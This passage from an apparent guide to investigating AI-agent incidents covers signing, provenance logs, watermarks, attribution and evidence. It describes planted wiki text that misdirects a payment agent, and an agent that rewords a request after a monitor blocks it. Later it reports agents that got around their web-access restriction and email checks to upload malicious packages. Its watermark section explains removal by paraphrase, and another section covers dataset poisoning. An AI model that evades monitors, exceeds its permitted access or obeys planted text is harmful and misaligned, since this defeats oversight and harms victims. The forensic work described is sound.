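Even with a reliable commit history, the released package may not match the public code. A build attestation addresses this with a signed statement of how a build service turned particular code into a particular file. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting the software supply chain, recommends a format based on in-toto, a general framework for signed claims about software. The format has fields for the build's settings, its inputs and their hashes, the builder's identity, and the start and finish times.

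On the Python Package Index, an attestation can link a file to the repository, the automated workflow and the exact commit that produced it (PyPI, 2024). Investigators can then trace a malicious package to a commit, and the commit to the account that uploaded it. Only 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation. For the rest, investigators must rely on the registry's record of which account or token uploaded the file.

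An attestation is a claim by the builder, and SLSA assumes that the builder recorded the process faithfully. SLSA also doesn't protect against a malicious producer. In one incident it lists, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, changed the code to redirect funds to themself. An attestation for that release could have been valid, and would have helped investigators trace the change to the contractor's account.

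Tracing a package to an account is less informative when someone has stolen the account. In the Shai-Hulud campaign, which PyPI described in 2025, attackers published malicious JavaScript packages through compromised accounts. Attackers can also misuse a company's signing system without stealing a key. *DiVerify* (2024) cites a North Korean group that used such a system to sign malicious versions of an application by the software company CyberLink. The signatures made these versions look legitimate.

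### Purchased and crowdsourced data

The company can trace the 12 suspect invoices to the contractor because it kept each supplier's deliveries separate. Many companies merge their training data, shuffle it, remove duplicates and renumber what is left. They then need a table that links every training example to its original file and delivery. Even then, if two suppliers delivered the same false invoice and the software removed one copy as a duplicate, the table may name only one supplier.

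The contractor may be able to trace the invoices to an individual worker, because labelling platforms usually give each worker an annotator number and record which items that worker handled. Even if annotator 17 handled all 12 invoices, that worker may not be responsible, because the contractor may have assigned them every invoice from this supplier. Investigators should check how the contractor assigned the work and who could change the files afterwards.

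### Signing the 800 invoices

The contractor might object that the company computed the arrival hashes itself, perhaps after altering the files. A signature by the contractor answers that objection.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that can cover datasets as well as models. Here is how the contractor could use it with Sigstore, a signing service that spares users from storing a long-lived secret key:

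1. The signing program hashes each of the 800 invoices and lists the file names with their hashes.
2. It creates a secret key and a public key. An employee logs in as data@contractor.example, and the login provider issues a token confirming that address.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the address to the public key for a few minutes.
4. The program signs the list and discards the secret key.
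5. Sigstore stores the signature, the certificate and a hash of what the contractor signed in a public log that only accepts additions.

The contractor delivers the invoices with a signature file. To check them a year later, the company gives the program the invoices, the signature file, and the signer's expected address and login provider. The program checks that the certificate names that address, that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, and that the signature matches the list. It then hashes the invoices again and compares the results with the list. The company has to specify the address because anyone with a suitable login can make a valid Sigstore signature.

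If everything matches, the evidence supports the conclusion that someone who could log in as data@contractor.example signed a list of 800 files at the recorded time, and that the company's files match that list. The false account number must therefore have been on the 12 invoices before the contractor's account signed them. If only those 12 fail to match, someone changed them after the signing, and investigators should look at everyone who has had access to the files since then, including the company's own staff.

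The statement doesn't name a person. Sigstore's *Security Model* treats a valid login token as sufficient proof that someone owns an email address, so someone who steals the password can sign too. Sigstore's *Threat Model* also warns that a valid signature does not guarantee that the signer had permission to sign. The address may also belong to a team. Users who check IBM's signed Granite models look for granite.preview@ibm.com, which appears to be a shared mailbox.

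The contractor can notice misuse by searching the public log for signatures that its staff did not make. If the contractor blames a thief, investigators should ask whether it monitored the log and whether the account signed anything else that day.

Signatures also protect only the files on the list, and Sigstore's library lets the signer leave some out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments in which the model's weights are signed but the templates and settings around them are not, so an attacker can change those without invalidating the signature. The contractor could make the same mistake by signing the invoices but not a spreadsheet of corrected bank details delivered with them.

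Dataset signing is recent. In April 2025, Google still described extending its model-signing work to datasets as a future goal. A signing format that can include datasets came out two months later. Some large companies now sign models. NVIDIA, for example, signs its models just before publishing them in its catalogue. Nobody seems to have counted how many data suppliers sign what they deliver.

### Content credentials

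Invoices often arrive as scans or photographs, and an image can contain text that a model reads. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, has a standard for recording the history of such files. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a credential contains statements about how someone created and edited the file, hashes that tie those statements to its content, and a signature. Whether to trust the statements depends on who signed them. For a photograph, the signature may identify only the camera and not the person who used it.

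The standard can also cover training data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends putting the credential for text data in a separate file, because text formats can't hold an embedded one. A fine-tuned model's credential can list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove a file's credentials. Use of the standard is also voluntary. A missing credential is therefore no reason to suspect a file.

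Existing credentials must also be treated with care. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that checking tools are not required to look for revoked certificates. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate after someone used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The researchers also replaced a signed image's timestamp and changed the location stored in a Google Pixel photo, and the tools did not detect either change. An official image from Arizona passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

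Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. An investigator can still use a C2PA credential as a lead, and should save the original file and check the certificate's status separately.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licences. It could help if the payment agent's fault was already in a model the company downloaded and fine-tuned.

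Public information often lacks the details needed to fill in such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 39% of the lists named a dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, in a broader set of 1.92 million models, 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model. These figures measure what publishers disclose, not how many companies issue bills of materials.

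Even a complete list might include a dataset of a million examples without recording who supplied each one. Li and colleagues rate these lists as partly useful for finding where a risk entered an AI agent, but not directly helpful for their other five audit questions.

### The records that AGATE keeps

Some newer tools track where an agent's data came from while it runs. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's tool calls against the company's rules and, where the agent's software allows it, blocks calls that break them. Its records also help investigators. When the agent reads a file or a tool reply, AGATE stores the source of the text and hashes of short stretches of it. If a later tool call contains matching text, AGATE can record the source, the matching field, the rule it applied and the authorisation behind the call.

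In the payment case, such a record might show that the account number in the transfer matched the one on the wiki page. AGATE also labels links between events as exact, inferred from the session, or heuristic, so investigators can see which links need more evidence.

The researchers rebuilt the graph of events from the stored records in 63 scenarios on two platforms, and it matched the live version every time. This shows that the records were consistent, but they could still be incomplete. Of 376 steps the researchers expected to find, the records contained 334 on one platform and 328 on the other. In another deployment, a tool's effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and no event recorded it.

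Matching text can also fail when an agent rewrites what it read. After AGATE blocked one request to delete emails, the agent changed the wording and a later request got through. An account number is easier to follow because it has to stay the same to work. AGATE's records can lead investigators to the wiki page, but they need the wiki's own history to find the account that edited it.

### From the wiki page to an employee's account

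Suppose replay has shown that the current wiki passage caused the wrong payment. The hash in the agent's log matches the passage in version 31 of the page, but the account that saved version 31 only corrected a heading elsewhere. Investigators go back through the page history and find that the false number first appeared in version 29, saved at 16:42 on 3 March by an account belonging to an employee in purchasing.

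Before relying on that, investigators need to rule out other ways the text could have reached the page. Many wikis let one page display text stored on another, so the change may be in the other page's history. A program that copies data from another system may save its changes under a single service account, or under the account of whoever set it up. Someone may also have restored an old version that already contained the false number, so investigators should search the whole history, including deleted versions.

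An administrator with access to the wiki's database could have altered the history. In this example, the backup from the night of 2 March contains version 28 with the correct number, and the next night's backup contains version 29. The web server's log, kept on a different machine, shows a login to the employee's account at 16:37 and a save request from the same session at 16:42. A forger would have had to alter the later backup and the server log as well as the wiki.

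The investigators can now say that a session logged in to this employee's account introduced the false number at 16:42 on 3 March. They still have to find out who was using the session. They should also search the company's emails, chats and files for the same number, in case it came from a fraudulent message.

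## What watermarks and writing style can show about the source

The wiki's history led investigators to an employee's account, but the false text may have started elsewhere, for example in a fraudster's email. Its wording may contain clues to its origin. A watermark is a statistical pattern that someone builds into generated text or a dataset so that its source can be tested later. Watermarks and similar marks can help with three separate questions:

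| Where the mark is | Question in the payment case | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| In an AI model's output | Did a particular company's model write the planted sentence? | Whoever has the secret key, usually the model's provider |
| In a dataset | Did the agent's model learn from a particular dataset? | The dataset's owner |
| In copies of a document | Whose copy did the fraudster work from? | The company that made the copies |

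### The favoured-token test

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one at random according to the probabilities it assigns. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to watermark text through these choices. Before each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a fixed share of the vocabulary, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. The selection changes with the preceding text, so no word is favoured throughout.

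The test requires the key but not the model. The tester works out which tokens were favoured at each position and counts how many of them the text contains. If the favoured share is g and the text has T tokens, an unmarked text should contain about gT favoured tokens by chance. The test compares the excess with the usual random variation:

z = (observed count − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Suppose a planted text has 200 tokens and g is 0.25. We would expect 50 favoured tokens if the text were unmarked, but the tester counts 80. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1, so z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Under the normal approximation, an unmarked text would score at least this high about 5 times in 10 million.

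That is strong evidence if traceback has already singled out this text. But if investigators scan 2.68 million texts, about the size of the smallest database in the RAGOrigin tests, they should expect about 1.3 false alarms at this threshold even if none of the texts is marked.

The real number of false alarms would be higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that z-scores produce more false positives than expected, and recommends an exact binomial test with a watermark that decides independently whether each token is favoured. The exact chance of 80 or more favoured tokens out of 200 is about 2.2 in a million, which would mean about six false alarms in the scan. Repeated text can also mislead the test. If an invoice repeats a sentence ten times, the tester should count it once, because the repeats add no new evidence.

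A watermark can only be embedded where the model has a real choice of tokens. If the watermark favours half the vocabulary and the model uses only favoured tokens, 16 tokens are enough for a z-score of 4. A watermark that only makes favoured tokens more likely takes more tokens to detect, especially in predictable text. An account number has to be exact, so it can't carry a watermark, and the sentence around it may be too short for one to be detected.

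### The EU marking duty and the watermarks in use

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. United Nations University points out that the accompanying Code of Practice does not cover texts under 200 tokens. A provider could therefore follow the code and still leave a planted sentence unmarked.

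Google has used its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Google published an evaluation on nearly 20 million live responses. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The model draws several candidates, such as "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "wet", from its normal probabilities. A secret key and the last few tokens determine pseudorandom scores for the candidates, which compete in pairs until one is left. A tester with the key recalculates the scores of the tokens in the text and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain.

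Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the mark, including several from before August 2026. The marking applies worldwide and to developers who use the models through an API. It may be unreliable on six of the older models if the user changes sampling settings such as temperature.

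OpenAI announced a different watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. It is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers have to switch it on. An attacker who generates planted text through the API can leave it off.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's test results on psychology texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. At that setting, scanning 2.68 million unmarked texts would produce nearly 27,000 false alarms. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), detection is difficult partly because textGrain deliberately preserves some of the model's normal randomness to avoid repetitive answers.

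The company in the payment case probably can't run either provider's test. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as police, regulators and independent researchers, and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI offers its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff objects in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that nobody can independently confirm a result, because only the provider has the key.

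Testing for a watermark without its key is unreliable. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published keyless test on Claude. It detected no watermark in any of ten configurations, although Anthropic says the model has one. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Claude Fable 5.1 that was absent from two models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the way those refusals clustered made the planned decision inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a pattern about as strong.

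### Removing and forging a mark

OpenAI's watermark weakens quickly when someone edits the text. Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports that the detection rate for 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% after someone replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that an attacker can remove a SynthID watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, and that even a fairly weak model works if it doesn't add a watermark of its own. The attacker can also avoid watermarks altogether by generating the text with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

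An investigator can therefore learn almost nothing from a negative result, because it is likely whether or not the text was marked. After the heavier editing in OpenAI's test, the detector would miss 83% of marked texts and report no mark in 99% of unmarked ones.

A positive result can mislead too. Suppose a supplier writes a long letter with Claude, and a fraudster changes only the account number. The rest of the wording still carries the watermark, so a careless investigator might take the test as evidence that the supplier's AI tool produced the false number. An attacker can also try to forge the watermark by collecting many of a model's outputs and estimating which words the watermark makes more likely. Researchers call this watermark stealing. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) counts how easily someone can forge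 a mark as part of its reliability.

An innocent text can also carry a genuine watermark. Stan (2026) warns in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic replies that a few corrections may leave too little for the detector to find, but acknowledges that the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. An employee who asked Claude to polish an honest wiki entry might therefore leave a detectable mark on it. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, told Fan that a watermark is only a lead for tracing a text's origin.

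### Asking a provider which account generated the text

If the police find a Claude watermark, they know which provider to ask, but not which customer generated the text. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether its mark is present.

A watermark could also identify the account that generated the text. *BiMark* (2025) describes a research design that hides a message in the text. The message would need 30 bits to distinguish a billion accounts, which is a lot to fit into a short text. A provider could instead give each account its own key, but then it would have to test the text against every key. Using the favoured-token test above with the 80-token threshold, checking a billion keys would produce about 2,200 false matches.

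Searching the provider's logs is more promising, if the provider has kept its models' outputs. The false account number is a good search term because few other conversations will contain it. The attacker may have added the number afterwards, so the provider should also search for the surrounding phrases. If the provider kept only hashes of whole outputs, a single changed comma would prevent a match.

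The provider can't answer if it has deleted the outputs or agreed with the customer not to store them. If the attacker used the model through another company's app, the logs may identify only that company. The provider will probably also want a legal order before it names a customer, although some providers publish reports on misuse they discover themselves.

When a search does find the text, the timing matters. In the payment case, the sentence with the false number appeared on the wiki at 16:42 on 3 March. If an account generated that sentence at 16:30, there is reason to question its owner. If the sentence first appears in the logs the next morning, in a user's prompt, someone may have pasted in the wiki page to ask about it.

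### Detecting whether a model learned from a marked dataset

The company might also suspect that the agent's original model learned from a dataset later found to contain false invoices. If the model's provider denies using it, a watermark in the dataset could help settle the question, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) tests for this by counting tokens that the watermark favours.

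Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, developed a test that uses poisoning for a harmless purpose. The dataset's owner teaches any model trained on the data a secret response to a secret prompt, although the data contains neither of them:

1. The owner chooses a random string of tokens as the secret prompt and another as the response.
2. With a similar model, the owner creates texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the secret pair. Training on these texts pushes a model towards the secret response.
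3. The owner scatters the texts through the dataset before releasing it.
4. Later, the owner gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's most likely predictions, for example its top 20.

The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token would be in the top 20 about once in 2,457 tries. Four secret responses of five tokens each contain 20 tokens in total, and the probability that even three of them would be hits by chance is about 8 in 100 million.

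The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which came from the planted texts. The test gave a p-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, the probability that a model that had not learned from the dataset would do at least as well by chance. The best competing method tested gave about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and needed more access to the model's predictions.

Such a tiny p-value rules out luck, but a dishonest owner could still cheat by questioning the model first and then choosing a "secret" that matches its answers. To prevent this, the owner should deposit a hash of the secret with an outside party before releasing the data. Someone else could also copy the planted texts into another dataset, so a positive result does not show who supplied the data to the model's developer.

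The planted texts are also easy to remove because they look like strings of unrelated words. A standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. The owner also needs to know which tokens the model uses. Bouaziz and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the secret survives later training. They didn't test fine-tuning data, so the result does not show that the contractor could mark 800 invoices this way.

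### Marking copies of a document

Suppose the company sends its list of suppliers' bank details to 40 people, and a fraudulent email later quotes from it. If each person received slightly different wording, the quotation may identify the copy that the fraudster used. Two possible wordings in each of six places give 64 versions, enough for everyone. But if the fraudster changes one word, the quotation might match another recipient's version instead. With 20 such places, two randomly chosen versions differ in about ten of them, so a small edit is unlikely to incriminate the wrong person.

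The company has to keep a secure record of who received which version. It can then also compare the fraudster's text with the original copy to find what else changed. A full paraphrase would remove the marks, and two recipients who compared their copies could find the differences and mix the versions. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, which someone may have stolen or forwarded.

### Writing style

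Authorship analysis compares a disputed text with writing by known people, using habits such as how often they use common small words, how they punctuate and which spelling mistakes they make. A planted sentence of 20 words contains few examples of any habit.

If an AI model wrote the text, most of the stylistic habits in it come from the model. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Detection services such as Pangram look for clues like these, so they can work without the watermark key. Such clues may show that AI probably wrote the text, but 40 employees using the same chatbot could all produce similar sentences.

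Error rates from long, human-written texts don't apply here. A method that wrongly matched only 5% of innocent writers would be impressive for a single sentence. But if investigators used it to compare the sentence with writing by all 40 people who can edit the wiki, they should expect about two false matches. An expert who presents a style match should therefore report error rates from tests on AI-written texts of the same length, with a similar number of suspects.

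The comparison samples can also cause problems. If an employee uses AI to draft emails, those emails may show the chatbot's style instead of the employee's. An attacker can also give a chatbot a few of a colleague's emails and ask it to imitate them.

The facts in the sentence may be more useful than its style. If it includes an internal supplier code or an unusual misspelling of the supplier's name, investigators can search for that detail along with the account number. That might lead them to a message the author had read, or to a group of people who knew the code.

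## From an account to a person, group or state

The wiki's records show that someone logged in to the purchasing employee's account added the false number at 16:42 on 3 March, but not who that person was. Investigators of computer intrusions face this problem all the time. Their methods are mostly designed for attackers who leave behind programs, servers and months of activity, while the attacker in the payment case may have left only one sentence.

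Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between attribution to a machine, to the person who carried out the attack, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which of these an investigation needs depends on how the answer will be used. The company can block a machine without knowing who used it, but the police need to identify someone to charge. Lin adds that naming the party ultimately responsible is largely a legal and political question.

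### The evidence and the frameworks

Investigators draw on seven main kinds of evidence, and an attacker can fake or avoid most of them.

| Evidence | What investigators look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers, domains and network addresses that also appear in earlier attacks | Attackers rent servers or break into other people's |
| Tools | Unusual code, settings and habits | Anyone can copy published code |
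| Working hours | When the attacker is active | The attacker may deliberately work at odd hours |
| Language | Spelling mistakes, untranslated words, keyboard settings | Foreign words are easy to plant |
| Payments | Who paid for the servers, and where stolen money went | Cryptocurrency, stolen cards and hired go-betweens hide the payer |
| Motive | Who gained, and whether the timing fits | Several parties may have gained, and a forger will frame a plausible one |
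| Human sources | Informants and insiders | Outsiders can't check what they report |

The Diamond Model organises this evidence around four points: the adversary, the infrastructure, the capability (tools and methods) and the victim. Investigators use what they know about one point to learn about another. In the payment case, the victim is the company, the capability is a planted sentence and the use of an employee's login, the infrastructure includes the bank account that received the money, and the adversary is unknown. If a second company finds the same bank account number in its wiki, it is a second victim, and its logs may contain evidence that the first company's logs do not.

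The Q Model, from 2015, divides attribution into levels. The tactical level covers how the attack worked, the operational level covers what kind of attacker could have organised it, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Political stakes affect how much effort a government puts into attribution. The US intelligence community's 2018 guide to cyber attribution lists five indicators: tradecraft, infrastructure, malware, intent and information from outside sources. It gives most weight to tradecraft, the attacker's habits, because habits are harder to change than tools.

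### How a cluster becomes a named group

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its three-stage rules for naming a group.

1. **Activity cluster.** Analysts usually need at least two related events, such as the same malicious file at two banks. They write down why they think the link is more than coincidence. They don't need to know who is responsible.
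2. **Temporary group.** The analysts are now confident that a single actor is involved. They normally watch the activity for at least six months and map it on the Diamond Model.
3. **Named actor.** This requires high confidence, several reliable sources, and several pieces of evidence for each of the model's four points.

The security firm Anvilogic traces one group through these stages. Unit 42 first wrote about it in June 2023 as the cluster CL-STA-0043, made it a temporary group in May 2024, and later named it Phantom Taurus. The name labels activity that appears to have one source, not a person. Other companies may label the same activity differently. The UK government has listed nine names for a single Russian unit, so an expert who cites two reports on groups with different names may be counting the same evidence twice.

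Unit 42 also grades each piece of evidence with a letter for the source's reliability (A to F) and a number for the information's credibility (1 to 6). Its own monitoring data start at A, and analysts lower the grade if they find signs that someone interfered with the logging. A company could grade its wiki log the same way.

By these standards, a single edit to one wiki would usually be too little evidence to define even an activity cluster. The police could still identify the person who made the edit, but a consultant who attributes it to a famous hacking group needs much more evidence than the edited sentence.

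### What "high confidence" means

In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was "almost certainly (95%+)" behind nine attacks. "Almost certainly" is the probability that the judgement is true, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence for that probability. For example, someone who has carefully examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%.

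Sophos, a security company, adapts its definitions from a US intelligence scale. High confidence requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and assumptions, and a low potential for deception. Analysts must also have considered alternatives. Sophos warns that such a judgement can still be wrong. The 2018 US guide requires evidence beyond reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative. Analysts apply this test themselves, with no defence lawyer to question them, although its wording resembles the standard for a criminal conviction.

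Even a perfectly calibrated 95% judgement is wrong one time in 20. Nobody seems to publish how often high-confidence attributions are wrong, so a court can't look up an error rate as it could for a laboratory test. Within the intelligence community, a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) called for serious thought about refining or replacing confidence levels. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that when states publicly blame someone for an attack, they only sometimes cite technical evidence, and they give a confidence level or a probability in only a few cases.

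The last step, from an organisation to a state, may rest on more than technical evidence. In the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the technical assessment covers only the GRU. The government then judged that the Kremlin was responsible, based on that assessment and "the broader context". This kind of judgement is separate from the legal tests for when a state is responsible for a hacker's actions.

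### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make someone else look guilty. The standard example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony. It wiped files and disabled computers. The Games' website went down, visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost Wi-Fi.

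Within days, analysts had found links to several well-known groups. Cisco Talos, the research team of the network company Cisco, went through them:

| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It looks for a file called evtchk.txt. A bank theft in Bangladesh had used evtchk.bat. | Lazarus (North Korea) | A security company had already published the file name |
| It wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | The wiping code was public too |
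| It shares 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | Both borrow from Mimikatz, a free program |
| It creates encryption keys with a function previously seen only in one group's malware | APT10 (China) | This could be a real slip or a planted one |
| It spreads in a similar way to the NotPetya malware and contains unused pieces of a public attack program | NotPetya's makers | The pieces may be bait or leftovers |

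The security company Intezer Labs announced the Chinese links on 12 February. Microsoft reported that the malware used an attack program called EternalRomance, but retracted the claim a couple of days later. Others were more careful. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, suggested that so many contradictory overlaps might themselves be a sign of a false flag.

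*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes the best clue, a match in the malware's "Rich header". Microsoft's development software writes this block into a program file, listing the tools that built the program and how many components each one produced, so it can work as a fingerprint. The header in the wiping component matched a Lazarus program exactly and matched no other file that Kaspersky had ever collected.

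But the attack didn't fit Lazarus. The sister of North Korea's leader was at the opening ceremony, and Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". Kaspersky's analysts therefore compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe, and found that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a development tool from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that tool came out, and its startup code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

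Securelist also reports a second version of the wiper, which the attackers apparently built in a hurry after the attack on the hotels had begun. They had removed a 60-minute delay, and this version had a genuine header, probably because they had forgotten to forge it.

Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was behind it. Kaspersky's analysts noticed that the attackers' hosting and VPN services were similar to those used by Sofacy, a Russian-language group, but thought someone might be framing Sofacy as well. The attackers were active mostly outside Korean office hours, either to avoid attention or because they lived in another time zone. The Washington Post had already reported that anonymous US officials blamed Russian military spies. Kaspersky dismissed such stories as unverifiable rumours, but US prosecutors later reached the same conclusion as the officials.

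In October 2020, a grand jury indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455 (US Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The department alleges in the indictment that, in the months before the attack, the group studied Lazarus malware to imitate it. Much of the case concerns accounts and servers, which the forged header did not hide. One officer allegedly created email accounts from infrastructure that the group also used in the attack. Shortly after launching the malware, the group logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news about its effects.

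The alleged motive was revenge for Russia's suspension from the Games over doping. The suspension came on 5 December 2017, but prosecutors say the group began preparing phishing emails in early November. The doping dispute was already years old, so the motive is still plausible, though the timing alone proves little. The investigation took over two and a half years and had help from several governments and from Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. The charges remain accusations unless a court convicts the officers.

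### Why planted text is harder to attribute

Kaspersky's analysts caught the forgery because a program file contains many details that have to agree with one another. A planted sentence contains hardly any such details, so if an attacker adds a few words of Russian, there may be nothing in the text to show that they are a disguise.

Matching wording is also weak evidence that two incidents had the same attacker. Once someone publishes a hidden instruction that works, other attackers can paste it into their own pages, much as several groups built on Mimikatz. A shared bank account number is better evidence because each attacker needs to receive the money, although one go-between may serve several gangs.

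An attacker who only posts a product review, edits a public wiki or sends an invoice leaves no malware, stolen password or control server to examine.

### What AI providers' records can show

An attacker who uses a commercial chatbot leaves records with its provider, such as logins, payment details and prompts. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October 2026 that it had banned two groups of accounts, one running a Russian influence campaign in Latin America and the other running an Iranian one. Both cases show what a provider can learn from its records, though neither involved manipulated inputs to an AI system.

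The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to unspecified superiors about their own operation, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the operators appeared to control a research centre in Latin America through a made-up person. The centre's local staff seem not to have known whom they were working for. They wrote much of its published material themselves, so analysing the style of that material would have led investigators to people acting in good faith.

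In the Iranian case, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles. The bylines appeared separate to readers, but OpenAI could connect them to one group of accounts.

Prompts can also contain clues to a user's origin that are missing from the finished text. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that "very likely" came from Russia. *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign* reports that the users wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and asked for text mainly in English. They also told the model to remove wording that might give away the text's Russian origin.

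The records have limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators in the October case connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia. Their superior remains unknown. Operators may also exaggerate their success when reporting to a boss, so their claims need checking. A provider also sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the activity as "consistent with" the work of a marketing company, but OpenAI could not confirm which other firms' models the operators had used to make videos.

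Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's analysis because the company publishes its conclusions and selected examples but not the account records. A court would probably need the records and a witness who can explain them.

### When an AI agent created the account

The user behind an account may not be a person. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. On 11 May 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got around the site's email checks and opened many accounts. They opened more with disposable email addresses, then uploaded over 100 malicious files that turned a related site into a tool for collecting web data. OpenAI said the agents were not supposed to have web access and had found a way around the restriction.

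Outside researchers, including the nonprofit Nightingale, traced the attack to an AI company, although disposable addresses and mass registration would normally suggest a criminal. Apparently nobody had told the agents to attack the site. The company's connection became public four months after the attack.

Several of the usual clues to who is behind an account lose their value when an AI agent is involved. The agent can work at any hour and write in any language, and its habits may come from the model. Investigators therefore depend on the operator's logs. If planted text misdirected the agent, they also have to trace that text.

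### Getting records from other countries

The records that could name a person are often spread over several countries. Securelist traced an Olympic Destroyer control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria, which voluntarily shared its customer's details. The customer had used a ProtonMail address and connected from a Norwegian IP address that belonged to NordVPN, a VPN service. A related domain had a Swedish address and phone number. Its contact email also appeared in the records of a small network in Kazakhstan, but Securelist could trace it no further.

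Most companies want a legal order before they hand over data, and police usually can't enforce one abroad. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities ask another's to obtain the evidence under the second country's law. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. If a provider deletes its login records after six months, a request that takes that long will be too late. Police should therefore first ask for the data to be preserved. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets member countries ask each other to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare the full request.

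Faster routes now exist. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, authorities in one participating country can send an order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets foreign authorities go directly to American providers if their country has an agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom does.

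These are tools for criminal investigations. The company in the payment case can't use them itself, so it should report the theft quickly and give the police exact account names, network addresses and times. No order will help if a VPN service kept no records.

### Was it the employee?

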